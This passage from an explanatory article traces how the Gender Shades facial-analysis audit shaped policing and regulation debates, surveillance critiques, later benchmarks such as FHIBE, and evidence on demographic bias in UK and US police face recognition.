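The problem grew as companies tried to repair their data, for example with IBM's Diversity in Faces. Raji and colleagues also describe a start-up's deal with the government of Zimbabwe for access to millions of citizens' faces through sources such as street cameras and a national face database. Such a deal can make a company's data more representative while exploiting the people the company claims to include.

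Raji and colleagues admit that CelebSET also had a consent problem. The celebrities had not agreed to appear in a benchmark, and the researchers had no practical way to reach them. An offer to remove pictures on request would do little for people who did not know they were included.

Balancing the groups also exposed some people more than others. Raji and colleagues estimate that a picture of a Black person in their reference data was twice as likely to be included in CelebSET as a picture of a White person. The difference appears much bigger in the full source collection, which by their counts had 29,613 pictures of Black people and 338,896 of White people. CelebSET took 800 from each group, so a picture of a Black person was about eleven times as likely to be included.

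In June 2019 the PPB was still available for non-commercial use. By the paper's fifth anniversary, the Algorithmic Justice League had withdrawn the whole benchmark, including the African portraits, because European data protection law now covered many of the portraits. The league announced a dataset of the original outputs from the three companies' products, which other researchers can use to check the published error rates. Without the portraits, they cannot relabel the faces on a newer skin scale or run a new product on the same pictures unless they rebuild the benchmark themselves.

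Later projects changed both the labels and the way they found people. In 2022 Google released the Monk Skin Tone scale, ten shades that the sociologist Ellis Monk designed to represent darker skin better. For Casual Conversations (2021), Meta paid people to appear in videos and asked them their age and gender, although annotators still assigned Fitzpatrick types. Meta's FACET (2023) adopted the Monk scale but went back to having annotators judge gender, which it called "perceived gender presentation".

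Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE (2025), comes closest to what the critics asked for. Its participants agreed to take part, received payment and gave their own pronouns and ancestry. They can also withdraw their pictures later. Each withdrawal changes the benchmark and makes new results a little harder to compare with old ones, a problem Raji and colleagues had foreseen for CelebSET.

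## Police use, regulation and whether accuracy testing legitimizes surveillance

Lawmakers and campaigners cited Gender Shades in debates about police face recognition, although it did not test software that identifies people. The audit drew criticism from some Black writers, who feared that it would lead companies to build better surveillance tools, and from defenders of the technology, who argued that companies had since closed the accuracy gaps and that bans were based on old results.

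### How the audit entered policy

In September 2018, seven months after the audit, Senator Kamala Harris and several colleagues wrote to the FBI and two other federal agencies to ask what they were doing about bias in software that analyses faces. Members of Congress also had a more personal reason for concern, because in July the American Civil Liberties Union had run their photographs through Amazon's Rekognition, which wrongly matched 28 of them to mugshots. The ACLU's test was more directly relevant to policing than Gender Shades because it tested face recognition.

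On 22 May 2019, Buolamwini presented the audit's error rates to Congress in her written testimony for the House hearing *Facial Recognition Technology (Part 1)*. She also described failures of face recognition, including the case of a Brown University student who received death threats after the technology wrongly identified the student as a suspect in the Sri Lanka Easter bombings. She cited a false-positive rate of 91% at South Wales Police and noted that US police forces published no comparable figures.

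The 91% is the share of the system's alerts that were wrong, not the share of passers-by it misidentified. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 people, 20 of whom are on a watchlist. A system that finds all 20 and wrongly flags one in 500 of the others will raise about 200 false alerts, so about 91% of its alerts will be wrong.

San Francisco's supervisors had voted eight days earlier to ban city agencies, including the police, from using face recognition. They warned in the ordinance that the technology would worsen racial injustice and threaten people's ability to live free of constant government monitoring. The threat of monitoring would remain even if the software made no mistakes. Oakland and Somerville, Massachusetts, passed bans the same year.

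The audit's direct influence on other proposals is better documented. In their CelebSET paper, Raji and colleagues reported that several proposed laws and their accompanying memos explicitly recommended using the results of audits such as Gender Shades as conditions for accrediting the technology or for a moratorium.

The European Commission also cited Gender Shades in its February 2020 white paper on AI, which preceded the EU's AI Act, and correctly said the finding was about determining gender. The Act, adopted in 2024, bans police from using live face recognition in public places, with exceptions such as searches for missing people. Its preamble mentions biased results, but also the feeling of being under constant surveillance.

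The protests that followed George Floyd's murder by a Minneapolis police officer probably explain the timing of the June 2020 sales halts, since Amazon had known of the re-test's findings for well over a year and had continued to sell to police. Two weeks after the murder, IBM said it would stop selling general-purpose face recognition. Within days, Amazon paused police use of Rekognition for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to US police until a federal law governed it. Science Friday's *Protests Shine Light On Facial Recognition Tech Problems* (2020) discussed the three announcements alongside that month's protests.

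The audits may help explain why companies chose to give up face recognition in particular. Six months before the halts, Axios' *A tug-of-war over biased AI* (2019) had called Buolamwini's research the spark of the backlash against biased AI, though it described the finding as a failure to "identify" faces. Buolamwini's audits had also named all three companies. They did not cover NEC, Cognitec or Idemia, which the UK Parliament's research office, POST, lists among the main suppliers to British police.

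### Who benefits from better recognition?

Nabil Hassein, a programmer and organiser in Brooklyn, raised the surveillance objection six months before Gender Shades came out. Hassein had heard Buolamwini describe wearing a white mask to make software detect her face, and wrote *Against Black Inclusion in Facial Recognition* (Hassein, 2017) in response. Hassein sympathised and supported the Algorithmic Justice League's goals "abstractly", but asked who would gain from software that could reliably identify Black people.

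Hassein thought the police would benefit from software that recognized Black faces more accurately. Georgetown University researchers had found that police face recognition databases covered half of American adults, and Baltimore police had used the technology to identify people in the uprising after Freddie Gray's death. Given this, he argued, software that fails on Black faces gives Black people some temporary protection, and fixing it removes that protection. He proposed banning police use of face recognition and suggested that activists build tools to defeat it, such as glasses that hide the face from cameras.

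The writer Zoé Samudzi argued against making facial recognition more accurate on Black faces in a 2019 Daily Beast article, *Bots Are Terrible at Recognizing Black Faces. Let's Keep it That Way*. Samudzi did not name Buolamwini, but responded to the usual argument that better accuracy would mean fewer wrongful arrests. Samudzi argued that police already stop Black people for "fitting the description" and that the prison system does not depend on arresting the right person, so more accurate software would make the system more efficient without making it fairer.

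In Samudzi's best example, from photography, a technical correction for dark skin directly helped a state control Black people. Film designed for light skin reproduced dark skin badly, so South Africa's apartheid government used a Polaroid camera with a 42% stronger flash to photograph Black people for the passbooks that controlled their movements.

Attempts to collect more varied data gave the critics further reason to worry. Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* recounts an allegation that Google sent contractors to photograph dark-skinned homeless people and give them $5 gift cards in return. In MediaJustice's *Google reportedly targeted people with dark skin to improve facial recognition*, the activist Malkia Cyril objected that nobody should aim to make such an invasive system easier to use against people of colour. An essay from the AI Now Institute linked the episode to "predatory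 inclusion", Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor's term for programmes that claim to include people but harm them more than they help. Google wanted the scans for unlocking phones rather than for police use, but the people it approached were poorly placed to refuse.

If the objection is right, a company shown to have a biased product will improve it and keep selling it. Microsoft, IBM and Face++ did improve their gender classifiers within seven months of hearing about the audit. But the 2020 halts show that public pressure can also lead companies to withdraw a product, at least from some customers.

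### Buolamwini's replies

Raji and Buolamwini had conceded part of this by January 2019. In the re-test paper, they warned that facial analysis could still be abused and threaten privacy and civil liberties even as accuracy gaps shrank. Raji later said in the Radical AI podcast episode *IBM, Microsoft, and Amazon Disavow Facial Recognition Technology* that she had long thought it was good enough if the software worked.

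In her May 2019 testimony, Buolamwini said that authoritarian governments, advertisers or personal enemies could abuse face-based tools "regardless of accuracy". She asked Congress to stop police from using face recognition and other facial analysis until it had adopted regulations in partnership with communities. She also recommended requiring consent in consumer products, limiting secret tracking and legally protecting researchers who test commercial systems.

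Her position still differed from Hassein's, because a moratorium can end. She also called it irresponsible for police to use systems that nobody had shown to be "fit for use on the intended population". A company could read that as an invitation to prove its system worked on Black people and then sell it.

In the 2020 CelebSET paper, Raji and colleagues, including Buolamwini and Gebru, argued that an audit can be a reason to halt a deployment but is not enough by itself to justify one. They also objected to laws that made a moratorium depend on audit results. A ban based only on unequal error rates is no longer justified once a company equalises them.

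The argument is sound, because an audit can reveal problems, but passing one rules out only the problems it tested for. Companies can still advertise a good score, though, and some lawmakers had already come to see audits as a form of approval, since they wanted to use them for accreditation.

Buolamwini's practical proposals are less consistent with this position. In late 2018, her group and Georgetown's privacy centre launched the Safe Face Pledge, which asked companies to respect human life and rights, address harmful bias, be transparent and write these commitments into their business practices. It also prohibited lethal uses. The pledge covered more than accuracy, but it was based on the assumption that companies could sell the technology responsibly, which Hassein doubted. Very few companies signed, and Buolamwini told Congress that many prominent vendors had declined. She took this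 as evidence that voluntary promises would not be enough.

In 2020, Buolamwini and three other computer scientists, led by Erik Learned-Miller, proposed a federal office for face recognition modelled on the Food and Drug Administration. A drug regulator weighs a product's benefits against its harms for a stated purpose and can refuse to approve it. Accuracy would be one part of such a review, so the proposal fits the view that an audit alone cannot justify deployment. But approval would also legitimize a product. Critics of surveillance would want to know whether the office could refuse a use such as identifying protesters even if the software made no mistakes.

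Buolamwini has kept to this broader position. Her 2023 book, *Unmasking AI*, has a chapter called "Costs of Inclusion and Exclusion". In a live interview on PRINT Magazine's *Design Matters*, posted in July 2026, she said that more inclusive datasets had not been enough because "accurate systems can be abused". She said the analysis also had to cover which technologies society wants in the first place. She added that people can opt out of airport face scans, although most do not know it.

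### Have the accuracy gaps closed?

The opposite criticism is that bans now rest on outdated evidence. The think tank ITIF argued in January 2020, based on NIST's data, that the best face recognition algorithms were neither racist nor sexist.

NIST's December 2019 study of 189 algorithms partly supported this, since the most equitable ones were also among the most accurate. But in database searches, which are closer to police work than one-to-one matching is, NIST found higher rates of false matches for Black women, though not with every algorithm.

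Newer results are also mixed. *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities* (Singal, 2026) reported in September that differences between groups persisted in one-to-one matching. The Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser's *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition* summarises a more favourable British test, which found no statistically significant differences between groups at two of the three confidence thresholds considered for operational use.

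The software that police use may be much older than the best available. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) evaluated the Cognitec algorithm that British forces use to search the Police National Database. The laboratory reused a 2022 Metropolitan Police dataset with photographs of 401 people. It searched for them among about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers of women and men from Asian, Black and White groups. Some searches were for people who had a picture among those images, and others were for people who did not. When the person had no picture there, any candidate scoring above the threshold was a false positive.

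| Confidence threshold | True matches found, all groups | False positives: Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

This is an intersectional evaluation of face recognition itself. At a threshold of 0.80, the false positive rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. The rates for all Black participants (5.5%) and all women (3.8%) don't show this gap.

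The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The test included 60 Black women, and the standard error on their false positive rate was 2.6 percentage points. Their rate was almost 100 times that of White women, but the White women's rate corresponds to roughly one false positive in about 800 searches, so one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly.

False positives put people already in the database at risk, since any of them can become a suspect. Most wrong candidates belong to the same group as the person in the search image. A strict threshold of 0.90 protected them by eliminating false positives, but the algorithm then found only 83.0% of true matches for Black men, compared with 90.5% for White men.

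Police chiefs had known about the bias since September 2024. According to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the National Police Chiefs' Council responded by raising the threshold, then reversed the decision a month later after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

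That drop is much bigger than the laboratory's results suggest, since over nine in ten true matches there met even a threshold of 0.90. Stills from security cameras are usually worse than the participants' photographs, so correct matches probably score lower in practice. Many of the lost leads may also have been wrong, but the police figures do not separate correct leads from wrong ones.

The government and the police chiefs would not tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that the operational setting finds over 99% of true matches. This suggests a threshold of about 0.80 or lower, because only those thresholds reach that figure in the laboratory's results. At those settings, Black women had a false positive rate of about 10% or more. Police run around 25,000 searches a month.

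Cognitec attributes the problem to the software's age. In Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, a company manager said upgrades since the tested version had greatly reduced bias. The government has bought a replacement algorithm, which the Home Office says can run without significant differences between groups. A second Home Office summary describes tests of an Idemia algorithm intended for a new national matching service. Defenders are therefore right that better algorithms exist, but anyone deciding whether to ban police use must consider the software officers have, and in this case the police went back to a setting they knew was biased.

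### What happens before and after a match

Even with a more accurate algorithm, police officers would still decide how to use its results. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. A face recognition search on a blurry security image had returned his old driving licence photograph. Police showed the photograph in a line-up to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft, and the contractor picked Williams. Police held him for about 30 hours. In a 2024 settlement, Detroit agreed that its officers would no longer make arrests based on face recognition results alone.

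Both sides can cite the case. A more accurate search might not have returned Williams's picture, but careful officers would also have checked where he had been before arresting him. His was one of several such cases. The University at Buffalo (2024) published the computer scientist Ifeoma Nwogu's account of false matches that led to wrongful arrests of people of colour.

British police describe human checks as their main safeguard. Trained operators are supposed to compare the faces, and investigators must find other evidence before acting. By November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to Wilding and Boffey, though nobody knew how many people police had questioned after a wrong match.

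A year later, the police inspectorate found that the checks did not always work. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that some investigators did not know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. Others acted without making enough further enquiries, and some users searched with pictures that were blurred or showed several faces. Inspectors also found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities.

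Some disparities arise before the software runs, so even an algorithm with no errors would not remove them. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports figures, also taken from The Guardian, on checks in 2025 in which officers photographed someone with a phone. People from ethnic minorities made up 24% of those scanned, compared with about 7% of the area's population and 11% of those arrested there.

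The contents of the database matter too. Harvard University's *Racial Discrimination in Face Recognition Technology* describes a loop in the United States, where discriminatory policing puts more Black people into mugshot collections, which exposes more of them to later searches. The National Physical Laboratory found that the mix of people police search for can have a greater effect than the algorithm's bias on who is wrongly returned as a possible match.

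US immigration enforcement is even closer to what Hassein feared. Since 2025, officers have used a phone app called Mobile Fortify to scan people's faces in the street and compare them with government databases, and people cannot refuse the scan. Better accuracy would prevent some wrongful detentions. It would also help officers find the people they are looking for, so whether to welcome it depends on what one thinks of their work.

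Britain is writing rules for face recognition, which police already use widely. In March 2026, 13 of the 43 forces in England and Wales were using live face recognition, according to POST. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new legislation and an independent watchdog in November.

Essex Police had paused its live facial recognition cameras after finding possible accuracy and bias risks, according to *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) by the ICO, the data protection regulator. Raji and colleagues defended this use of testing, in which evidence of a possible fault stops a deployment. But the ICO is working with the force to make sure it addresses those risks, and fixing them would remove the stated reason for the pause.
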